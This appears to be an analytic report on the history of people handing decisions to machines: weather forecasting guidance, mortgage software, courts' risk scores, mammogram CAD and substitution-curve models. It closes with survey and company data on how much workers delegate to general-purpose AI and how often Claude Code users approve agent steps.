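| 1973 | 17.7% | 6.4% | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| 1974 | 11.1% | 2.9% | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| 1975 | 6.7% | 2.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
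| 1976 | 3.9% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| 1977 | 5.6% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |

Forecasters were getting better at predicting temperature, although the first column looks like what Snellman feared. Their average error fell from 4.0°F in 1966 to 3.6°F in 1976, while the error of the guidance fell further, from 5.3°F to 3.7°F. Better guidance explains most of the narrowing gap, though some forecasters may also have stopped trying. The agency had introduced MOS for temperature in 1973 and a more detailed weather model for rain in 1976.

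Forecasters still had some advantage over automated guidance in the early 2000s. Dallavalle and Dagostaro followed 80 cities up to 2004 and found that local forecasters were still consistently better at predicting the day's highest temperature. Forecasters and the guidance differed very little on overnight lows in the warmer months, and the guidance was more accurate for second-day rain in three seasons between 2002 and 2004.

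These comparisons probably overstate how much forecasters added. The agency scored them against its "official" guidance, which was not always the best available. From 1993 to 2002 that guidance came from one ageing model, although forecasters could also consult newer ones. When the agency made a newer model's guidance official in 2002, the measured accuracy of the official temperature guidance for two to three days ahead improved strikingly.

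MOS did better still when Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, in *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts*, applied it to the model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They scored its forecasts at 79 places from September 2012 to September 2014. These were nearly as accurate as the official forecasts for daytime highs, and more accurate for overnight lows and rain. The scoring method put forecasters at some disadvantage in mountainous areas, and the Weather Service was not yet using this version of MOS routinely. Even so, after four decades, forecasters had little or no average advantage left over the best guidance for everyday weather.

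### Heavy rain and the choice of rival

Novak and colleagues studied a harder task, predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. They used the threat score, which divides the number of correct predictions by the number of times the event was predicted, happened, or both. A forecaster with 30 correct predictions, 30 misses and 40 false alarms scores 30 ÷ 100, or 0.30.

Over two decades, forecasters at the national centre scored 20% to 40% higher than two US models, and from 2008 to 2012 they scored 5% to 15% higher than the European model. The US models improved a great deal over the two decades. One model's score rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012, and at that rate it would have needed about 13 more years to match the score forecasters already had. An earlier study had put the gap at 14 years in 2001, so the gap between the model and the forecasters using it had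 hardly changed.

But this comparison is with raw model output, and a program can also do part of the forecasters' job, correcting known errors and combining several models. The centre had a program that blended models from several countries, corrected their biases and added local detail. In 2012 its heavy-rain forecasts were about as good as the forecasters', and its next-day ones were ready about an hour earlier. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected version of the European forecast was significantly better than the forecasters. Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to claim human superiority, and asked whether that superiority had already ended.

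Novak and colleagues had only two years of data on the corrected forecasts and looked at only a few kinds of weather. The forecasters also seemed to be learning, since their lead over the raw European model nearly doubled in five years. The researchers credited this partly to a new practice of starting from the best guidance and changing it only when the forecasters were confident.

### Why average scores can mislead

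Even a fair comparison of averages may miss the forecasts that matter most. Brooks, in *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting*, shows this with two imaginary forecasters and real guidance from 1993. That year, MOS next-day temperature forecasts were within 5°F of the actual temperature 85% of the time and within 10°F over 98% of the time. A person therefore had about 14 chances a year, out of 730 forecasts, to correct an error of more than 10°F.

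Two hypothetical forecasters correct a model's temperature guidance. Forecaster A leaves it alone when it will be exactly right and otherwise moves it 1 degree in the right direction. Forecaster B changes it only when it will be wrong by more than 10 degrees, and then predicts the temperature exactly. A reduces the error by 17.4% and B by 11.1%, but hardly anyone would notice A's corrections, while B might warn a city of an unexpected freeze at rush hour.

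Brooks used root-mean-square error, which squares each error before averaging and so already gives large errors extra weight. The Weather Service has mostly reported the plain average error for temperature, which makes B look even worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 forecasts are wrong by 3 degrees and two are wrong by 15, for an average error of 3.24 degrees. Moving all 100 forecasts 1 degree in the right direction cuts the average error by 31%, while fully correcting the two worst cuts it by 9%.

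Real forecasters seem to have some of B's skill. When those at Novak's centre changed a MOS temperature forecast by at least 8°F, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15% on average. Their more common small changes reduced it by about 5%. But they started from ordinary MOS forecasts, and a better starting forecast might have left fewer large errors to find.

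Brooks suggested scoring forecasters on how well they recognise the days when they can help, and then on how much they help on those days. Otherwise, managers looking for savings could use average scores to argue that forecasters add nothing.

### From writing forecasts to advising people

As the guidance improved, local forecasters moved from writing their forecasts as text to editing digital maps of temperature, wind, rain and other variables, which software then turned into words and other products. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) describes this shift, which began in the late 1990s. Snellman had feared that forecasters would do little more than put the guidance into words, a task the software now did.

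The meteorologist Cliff Mass thinks forecasters should stop routine editing too. In *Reforming the National Weather Service, Part 1* (2018), he compared the edited forecasts with the National Blend of Models, the agency's automatic combination of corrected forecasts. The blend was at least as good as the forecasters at predicting temperature up to a week ahead, and better at predicting rain. Neighbouring offices also edited their maps differently, so the forecast could change abruptly at the boundary between them. And editing produces only one forecast, while modern centres run a model many times to show a range of possible outcomes, which is far more than anyone could edit by hand.

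Mass proposed that forecasters watch the next few hours closely, step in when the models fail, and spend more time with the people who use forecasts. He pointed to the fires in California's wine country in October 2017, in which 44 people died. He argued that the weather behind them was highly predictable and that better communication could have prevented such deaths. Some private companies already worked roughly as he proposed. The Weather Channel called its approach "human over the loop", with forecasters supervising an automatic system and adjusting it where necessary.

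The main difficulty with this plan, which Snellman raised in 1977, is that forecasters who rarely make a forecast may not notice when the machine's forecast is going wrong, or know what to do about it. One reader replied to Mass with "Air France 447", the flight whose crew lost control after the autopilot disconnected. Forecasters could practise on past storms, as pilots do in simulators, but this would take some of the time Mass hopes to free.

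Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, think that as model guidance improves, forecasters will probably edit it only for dangerous or disruptive weather and spend more time helping officials decide what to do. They also argue that automation creates a need for more experts. Most of them are meteorologists and so have a professional interest in that conclusion, but they accept that some decades from now people might only develop the programs, check the results and deal with users.

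Full automation has taken longer than some expected. Brooks saw a significant probability that within 20 years people's only role would be to present forecasts. Twenty-five years after the date of Brooks's figures, Mass complained that forecasters still spent much of their time editing. In 2018, Mass guessed that people would stop contributing directly to forecasts in perhaps ten years.

### Hurricanes and the arrival of AI models

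Hurricane forecasting is a good test of whether human forecasters still add anything, because their advantage should be greatest in rare, dangerous weather. The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's track and strength every six hours, and after the season it compares these official forecasts with the models' predictions.

The centre first used AI models in its real-time operations in the 2025 season, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). These models learn patterns from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, and run much faster. The most accurate of these for storm tracks came from Google DeepMind. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between a storm's predicted and actual positions.

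| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's model had errors 15% to 18% smaller than those of the official Atlantic forecast from 24 to 72 hours ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model as slightly better from 12 to 72 hours, which understates the difference for most of that range. At five days, the official forecast was a little better in the Atlantic, but DeepMind's errors were 22% smaller in the eastern Pacific. The five-day figures are based on only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many of them for the same storms.

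The official Atlantic track forecast was more accurate than nearly every other forecast, and it beat the centre's automatic blends of several models at almost every range. Hurricane forecasters had therefore matched or beaten the kind of corrected blend that had caught up with human forecasters on rain and temperature. A new type of model then became more accurate than the hurricane forecasters.

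Forecasters did better on storm strength. In the Atlantic, the official forecast was about as accurate as DeepMind's, and in the eastern Pacific it was more accurate. Over three seasons, forecasters were also better than the available models at predicting rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds rise by at least 30 knots in a day. Storms that strengthen this quickly are especially dangerous because they leave people little time to prepare.

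### How forecasters used the new model

Forecasters could usually see a version of DeepMind's latest forecast before they issued their own, so they could have copied it, but when the season began they could not have known that DeepMind's forecasts would be the best. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that the centre spent 2024 and 2025 testing the new tools and learning to trust them. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began using AI models as guidance alongside the older ones. He singles out Hurricane Melissa, a difficult storm whose likely track and strength the AI models identified very early.

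At most ranges in 2025, at least one model matched or beat the official forecast for storm tracks, according to figures from Hogsett's own centre, although he also says the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model. His claim that AI and traditional models make different kinds of errors is better supported, and that difference gives forecasters a reason to consult both.

The gap appears to have widened in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports unofficial figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center, for the Atlantic and much of the Pacific up to 6 September. In these figures, DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, and one of the centre's automatic blends was more accurate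 than both.

In October, DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first predicted a track towards Louisiana (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026 (Commander 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*), so the Atlantic results alone will provide little evidence of which models are more accurate. The eastern Pacific had 10 hurricanes and will provide a better test.

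AI models also vary a good deal, as Lowry (2026) stressed in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. In 2025, the European centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well but storm strength very poorly. Forecasters who had trusted every AI model equally would have badly underestimated some storms.

Nobody outside the centre can tell from these scores how much weight forecasters gave to DeepMind's model in 2026. But they must still have been departing substantially from its tracks at longer ranges, because otherwise the two sets of errors would have been nearly the same. Some of this was deliberate, since officials have to order evacuations based on these forecasts, and a predicted track that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to act on. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually and accept somewhat larger errors.

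DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, were more accurate overall than the official ones but jumped around at first, while the official track shifted steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the correct track sooner. An average of track errors doesn't measure that steadiness, but it also can't show whether forecasters could have followed DeepMind more closely and still kept the forecast steady.

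## How fast machines took over, and when people took decisions back

The share of Fannie Mae's mortgages that went through its approval software rose from 9% to 56% in three years, while airlines took about forty years to cut the cockpit crew from five people to two. Loan shares and crew sizes are hard to compare directly, but when a history includes a machine's share of the work on two or more dates, a simple model shows how fast the machine took over.

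### The substitution model

John Fisher and Robert Pry published the model in 1971 to describe how one technology replaces another. They assumed that a new method competes with an old one for the same work and eventually takes over all of it. They also assumed that the new method's percentage growth is proportional to the share the old one still has. The new method therefore gains share slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, and slowly again when little work is left to take over. If f is its share in year t, then

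**f ÷ (1 − f) = exp(k(t − t₀))**

The left side is the ratio of the new method's share to the old one's. The two shares are equal in year t₀, and a larger k means a faster takeover. exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

At a share of 10% the ratio is 1 to 9, and at 90% it is 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the takeover time, the years needed to go from 10% to 90%, is 4.39 ÷ k. If a new method goes from 10% to 50% in five years, the ratio rises ninefold. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20, so k is 2.20 ÷ 5, or 0.44. The takeover time is 4.39 ÷ 0.44, or ten years, because going from 50% to 90% takes as long as going from 10% to 50%.

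The table applies this to five series. The mammogram figures, from AJMC, are the share of breast X-rays that radiologists read with software that marks suspicious spots. They cover X-rays paid for by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people.

| Series | First share | Last share | k | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae mortgages put through its software | 9% (1997) | 56% (2000) | 0.85 | 5.2 years |
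| Freddie Mac mortgages put through its software | 22% (1997) | 56% (2000) | 0.50 | 8.7 years |
| Trading in NYSE-listed shares on other markets | 21% (January 2005) | 75% (October 2009) | 0.51 | 8.6 years |
| Medicare mammograms read with software | 3.5% (2001) | 79.7% (2009) | 0.59 | 7.5 years |
| Pilots' career hours in aircraft with flight computers | 25% (1998) | 73% (2014) | 0.13 | 34 years |

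The first four takeover times are all between five and nine years, although lenders, stock exchanges and clinics had little in common. The trading figure is only a stand-in for automation. The New York exchange was replacing its own specialists with computers at the same time, so the figure probably understates how fast people's share of the work fell. The pilots' figures come from two groups and count whole careers, including years before flight computers existed, so they lag well behind the spread of computers in cockpits.

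A 2008 figure, from between the two dates, provides a partial check on the mammogram series. The fitted curve predicts 69% for that year, and *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports an actual share of 74%.

### Ceilings, reversals and short series

The mortgage series fits much less well after 2000. Fannie Mae's share would have reached 87% in 2002 if it had kept growing at the speed of the first three years, but it was 60%. A forecast based on only the 1997 and 1998 figures would have been 95%.

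One fix is to measure progress towards a ceiling below 100%. The takeover time falls from 5.2 years to 3.3 if Fannie Mae's ceiling was 62%, and to 3.6 if it was 65%. But nobody could have known the ceiling in 1999, when a forecast would have been most useful. The ceiling also applied only to Fannie Mae's own software, not to automated underwriting as a whole.

In other histories, adoption largely levelled off before it was complete. In two surveys of forecasters, 25% and then about 30% of forecasts came from a statistical method and were left unchanged. Airline cockpit crews have stayed at two people since the 1980s. The model cannot produce either result because it assumes that the old method is always replaced eventually.

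A logistic curve also predicts reversals poorly. High-frequency trading fell from 61% of US share trading in 2009 to 51% in 2012, and a logistic curve through those two points falls to 15% by 2025. The actual share in 2025 was close to 45%, though that figure covers a slightly broader group of firms. A logistic curve can't fit the use of portfolio insurance at all, because it moves in only one direction and portfolio insurance rose and then fell.

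A curve through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit can't show whether the model is wrong. Small errors in the points can also shift the estimate by years. The American Medical Association's surveys, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*, found that 38% of physicians used AI in their practices in 2023 and just over 81% in 2026. That implies a takeover time of about seven years, but if each survey were off by 5 percentage points, the takeover time could be anywhere from five to nine years. The surveys also count any use of AI, including summarising research, so even a precise estimate would not measure how fast physicians are handing over diagnoses.

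### Judges and risk scores

Reliance on machine recommendations seems to have fallen in criminal courts. Pretrial risk scores estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial, and sentencing scores estimate how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) explain that reformers hoped these scores would make decisions more uniform and keep jail for the people most likely to reoffend.

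In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a pretrial risk score, with a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people. Even that change wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just above and below the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but they followed only 44% of its recommendations to keep someone out of jail or prison.

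Courts were also supposed to calculate a score for every eligible defendant but did so for only about 70%. If the defendants without scores were otherwise similar, effective reliance on these recommendations was roughly 31% (0.7 × 0.44).

The score's influence was greatest in its first two years. It weakened in the third, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges kept out of jail and prison fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Training and novelty may have raised the early figures, or judges may have tried the score and decided it wasn't much help. One Virginia judge likened the score to psychics in an interview.

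Judges had a reason to disagree with the score even if its predictions were right. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult added only 9. Young people do reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. The increase would have been about 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. Demand planners predict the same number as their forecasting programs, but these judges wanted something the score did not measure.

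The courts may not have lost much by ignoring the score. It explained less than 2% of the variation in reoffending. Introducing it reduced neither overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders nor, as far as the data show, reoffending. This was partly because judges so often departed from the score, so the result doesn't show what full compliance would have done.

Fear of blame also affected what judges did. Judges may face public anger when someone they release commits a crime, but rarely when they jail someone harmless. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* argues that the politics of selecting and keeping judges hinders reforms like these. In Virginia, a separate score for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them a second opinion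 to point to if a lenient decision went wrong.

Two further findings from Kentucky show that a score's effect depends heavily on how a court uses it. Albright studied 2011 to 2013, when the recommendations given to judges changed but the underlying predictions did not, and found that the recommendations influenced bail decisions. Albright (2025) examined a programme that automatically released low-level arrestees without bail. It cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%, while missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points and rearrests did not rise significantly. These were the easiest cases, so the programme might not have worked as well for others. Still, the effect was much larger than when the state gave judges a recommendation and let them decide.

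Courts have kept risk scores despite all this. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that most US courts now use them before trial. *Judging Risk* found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations up to 66% of the time. Counting the courts that use scores would therefore show a steady rise, even where judges were paying less attention to the scores.

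### Software that reads mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks spots on a mammogram that might be cancer, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998, but three years later radiologists were using CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* explains that low fees had led to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms, and that Medicare responded by paying more for readings that used CAD. CAD use then rose very quickly.

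Evidence against the software appeared while clinics were still buying it. A study of clinics from 1998 to 2002 found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. Another, published in 2011, found that radiologists using CAD called back more healthy women without finding a larger share of cancers. One of the largest studies followed 271 radiologists and about 324,000 women from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, the gap was wider, at 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. That result comes from a subgroup, and clinics may have used CAD more on difficult images.

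Radiologists must have dismissed the great majority of the software's marks. Even on optimistic assumptions, CAD would place 2,000 to 4,000 false marks per 1,000 women to find one extra cancer, but radiologists in the large study called back only about 87 of every 1,000 women. They seem to have relied on the software more when it marked nothing. In one experiment, radiologists were less likely to treat a visible abnormality as suspicious if CAD had missed it.

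Most clinics kept using CAD as the bad results accumulated, although John Keen and colleagues had expected them to give it up. According to Radiology Business, the researchers found that 91.4% of facilities with digital mammography used it in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. They suggest that radiologists found it useful for spotting tiny calcium deposits, or did not know of or accept the evidence against it. Clinics also had a financial reason to keep it, because they received much of the more than $400 million a year that it added to health costs. AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain* reported that one Oregon insurer decided to stop paying for CAD after a negative study, but reversed the decision before it took effect.

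Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018, according to Imaging Technology News (2022). If clinics had kept the software mainly for the money, use should have dropped after that, but Keen's count ends in 2016, too early to check.

Newer AI programs now do the same job. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55.6% of the breast radiologists who answered a May 2024 survey used AI-based CAD, though only 7% of those invited replied. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that 47% of 215 breast radiologists in a survey published in August 2026 had adopted AI for detecting cancer. The gap between the two surveys could easily be due to chance. Both figures are well below 92%, but they count radiologists who use the new software, while the 92% is the share of facilities that used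 any CAD software. None of these figures records a fall in use, so they don't show that use fell and then recovered.

The new programs may be repeating part of the old pattern. In the 2026 survey, 59.3% of radiologists without AI expected it to reduce call-backs, but only 34.7% of those with AI said it had. Cost was the most common barrier to adopting AI.

### What people did after failures

After the 1987 crash, portfolio insurers lost business, but exchanges expanded electronic order routing and added trading halts. After the 2010 flash crash, exchanges limited how far a single stock's price could move. US regulators required airlines to give pilots more manual flying practice in simulators after Air France 447 crashed. Loan buyers raised the minimum scores in the software they already used after the 2008 mortgage crisis.

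So the usual response was to regulate the machine or train its users, and to keep using it about as much as before. Portfolio insurance is the exception, and its customers could leave by ending a contract and buying options instead. In Virginia, reliance on the score declined without a disaster, as judges gave it less weight one case at a time. A gradual decline like this attracts much less attention than a crash and is easy to miss unless somebody keeps records.

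| History | Gauge | Start | Speed | Ceiling or latest level | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crews | People in the cockpit | 1940s | Five to two in about 40 years | Two pilots | Stall |
| Autopilots | Share of flying time | 1930s | No early figures | About 90% or more | Ratchet |
| Stock orders | Share executed by computer | 1976 (electronic routing) | About 30 years, with the last step in months | Nearly all | Ratchet |
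| Portfolio insurance | Assets covered | Early 1980s | At least $55 billion by 1987 | Lost customers after 1987 | Oscillation |
| US mortgages | Share of loans put through software | 1995 | Takeover in 3 to 9 years | About two-thirds | Ratchet |
| Demand planning | Share of forecasts left unchanged | 1990s or earlier | 25% to 30% between two surveys | About 30% | Stall |
| Weather | Forecasters' lead over next-day temperature guidance | 1970 | 17.7% to 5.6% in four years | Little or no lead in everyday weather | Stall, with people still editing |
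| Virginia sentencing | Low-risk defendants kept out of jail and prison | Early 2000s | 45–50% in the early years | 35–40% by 2017 | Slow fall |
| Mammograms | Share read with CAD, then share of facilities | 1998 | Takeover in about 7.5 years | 92% of facilities in 2016 | Ratchet to 2016, then unclear |

### Why the paths differ

Competition on speed explains the automation of stock trading well, but it can't be the general cause of automation. Mortgage lending and mammography had no such competition, yet both adopted software faster than the stock exchange did.

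More of the histories fit the idea that people overrule software less when doing so takes more time or loses them money. A mortgage lender that overrules the software may be unable to sell the loan, and a grocer's planners have no time to change most of their forecasts. Judges and drug companies' product managers can overrule the machine with little effort or loss, and they often did. Mammograms fit too, if radiologists and clinics are considered separately. Radiologists dismissed most of the software's marks, which took a few seconds each. Clinics kept the software, and would have lost extra fees by dropping it.

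Blame can lead people to accept or reject a machine's recommendation, depending on which mistakes they will be blamed for. Snellman's weather forecasters were criticized if they departed from the guidance and were wrong, so they had a reason to accept it. Judges are criticized if they release someone who reoffends, so it is risky for them to follow a recommendation to release, although a low risk score can also help them defend the decision.

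Quick feedback seems to reduce overrides less than one might expect. Weather forecasters learned within days how accurate they had been, yet they kept editing machine forecasts for decades after their average advantage had nearly gone. Business planners often got no feedback, and they kept making changes too. Feedback can improve overrides, as Snellman's weekly rankings may have done, without making them less frequent.

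Who chooses the system may be the most useful of these explanations. In the histories where reliance seems to have risen without falling back, loan buyers, exchanges, airlines and clinics chose the machines, and individual users could not easily opt out. Judges and planners also had systems chosen for them, but they kept the final say over each case, and reliance stalled or fell. This reasoning is partly circular, because people with the final say can by definition override more. Kentucky is a better test because it tried both arrangements, and automatic release had the larger effect.

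With five explanations to choose from, a researcher could make almost any account fit the nine histories. Several of the causes also occur together. Stock traders, for instance, faced competition on speed, a high cost of intervening and employers who chose the software.

### The histories that are missing

The nine histories cover only work that people automated. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with child-protection workers, cites a 2018 survey in which most Americans opposed algorithmic aids in criminal justice, hiring and some consumer decisions. Where such opposition prevented a program from being used at all, there is no adoption curve to measure.

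Documented cases make automation look faster than it usually is because they leave out the programs that never took over. Suppose people invent programs for ten kinds of decision. Four take over in eight years, and the other six never get past a trial. The documented cases all have a takeover time of eight years, but people still make six of the ten kinds of decision after twenty years.

Takeover time also excludes the years before a method reaches 10%. Durand published his study of credit scoring in 1941, but Fannie Mae's software still handled only 9% of the company's mortgages in 1997. The takeover took five years counting from 1997, but about sixty counting from Durand's study.

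Some omissions have the opposite effect. Automatic telephone exchanges and lifts replaced their operators so completely that hardly anyone now thinks of connecting a call or stopping at a floor as a decision people handed to a machine.

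## How much people now delegate to general-purpose AI

Autopilots, credit scores and forecasting programs were each built for one kind of decision. General-purpose AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2022, will attempt almost any task that a person can put into words. After four years of wide use, there are at least two measurements of several of the quantities tracked for older systems. Much of the most detailed data comes from companies that sell AI, particularly Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These companies can observe how people use their products, while independent surveys mostly rely on self-reports.

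### How many workers use it, and for how much of their work

The polling company Gallup has asked US employees since 2023 how often they use AI in their jobs.

| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 11% | 4% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
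| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The 2023 figures come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and *AI at Work, Quantified*. The 2025 figures come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and the latest two rows come from Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Workers are taking up AI more slowly than before, but those who already use it are using it more often. If the growth from August 2025 to August 2026 followed the substitution model, the share of workers who use AI at all would take about 14 years to rise from 10% to 90%, while the share who use it weekly would take 10 years and the share who use it daily would take 8. Rounding alone could put the last figure between 7 and 10 years, and the model assumes that every worker will eventually use AI, which is doubtful for cooks and drivers. But Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in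 the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* described the same pattern at the end of 2025, when daily use grew and the total number of users did not.

Daily use also varies widely by industry. In August 2026 it was 44% in technology companies and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks.

Someone who uses AI every day may use it for only five minutes a day. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run a separate national survey, estimated that American workers spent 4.1% of their working hours using generative AI in November 2024 and 5.7% in August 2025, when nearly half of employees used AI at least occasionally. Even these figures include time people spent checking or rejecting the answers.

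### Handing over a task or working on it together

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in early 2025, is meant to measure how much of a task people hand over. An AI model sorts a sample of conversations with Claude into five types, two of which count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user sets a task, such as a translation, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user mainly reports what happened, such as by pasting in each new error message until a program works. In the other three types, which count as augmentation, the user refines a piece of work together with Claude, asks for feedback on their own work, or asks for an explanation.

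Anthropic (2026) published these figures in January for Claude.ai, its chat service. A few conversations fitted neither group.

| Month | Automation | Directive conversations only | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% | 52% |

Augmentation then rose slightly to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Some of this apparent oscillation probably reflects work moving to another product. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that coding was shifting from the chat service to more automated channels, including Claude Code. Claude Code is an agent, a program that carries out many steps towards a goal, such as editing files and running commands.

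Suppose all tasks start in the chat service, and people hand over 50 of every 100. If 20 of those 50 move to Claude Code, the automated share of chat falls from 50% to 38% (30 of 80), although people still hand over 50 of every 100 tasks overall.

People delegate more in Claude Code, even when they want the same thing. Anthropic (June 2026) found that a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in its chat-style products but a single prompt in Claude Code. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate even more. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (September 2025) classed 77% of that traffic as automation and 12% as augmentation. The automated share had dropped sharply by February 2026, but the two dates are hard to compare because much of the traffic by then came from Claude Code, which splits each job into many small requests.

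The classifier also leaves out what people do after the conversation ends. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper in the series, warned that users may edit Claude's answer elsewhere, so some conversations that look like automation could be collaboration. The classifier can understate reliance too. Someone who asks Claude to explain two pension plans and then picks the one it favours has relied on it for the decision, but the conversation would count as learning. The automation share therefore measures how people ask for help, and effective reliance could be higher or lower.

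### Approving an agent's steps

Many agents ask permission before they change a file or run a command, and the share of these requests that users reject is closer to an override rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%. Rejections therefore seem to have fallen from 7% to 3%, perhaps because the agent improved, users became less attentive, or the mix of requests changed.

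When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. These percentages are approximate because an AI model read the transcripts and judged who made each decision. Both results suggest that people are keeping control of the goal while delegating the steps, much as investors did when they let programs execute their trades.

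In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without manual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That shift is close to the move from approval to veto on the ten-level scale of automation, and it depends on people noticing trouble in time.

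Experienced users of the chat service show the opposite pattern. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer directive instructions than newer users and more often refined their work with Claude. They may have learned that this gets better results, or they may always have been more demanding. People who were disappointed and left are missing from both comparisons.

In August 2026 Anthropic automated most of these approvals by default. New Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans now start in a mode where an automated check lets safe steps through and blocks risky ones. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps. Users can switch back, and the system returns to manual approval if the check blocks three steps in a row. But users who keep the default will approve very few steps, whatever they think of the agent. Before the change, about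 a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission requests.

Anthropic published the 97% figure to justify this change, so it had a reason to present manual approval as a formality. Independent surveys found a similar but weaker pattern. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

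Developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to check their requests less closely. Those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who knew of none (70% compared with 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

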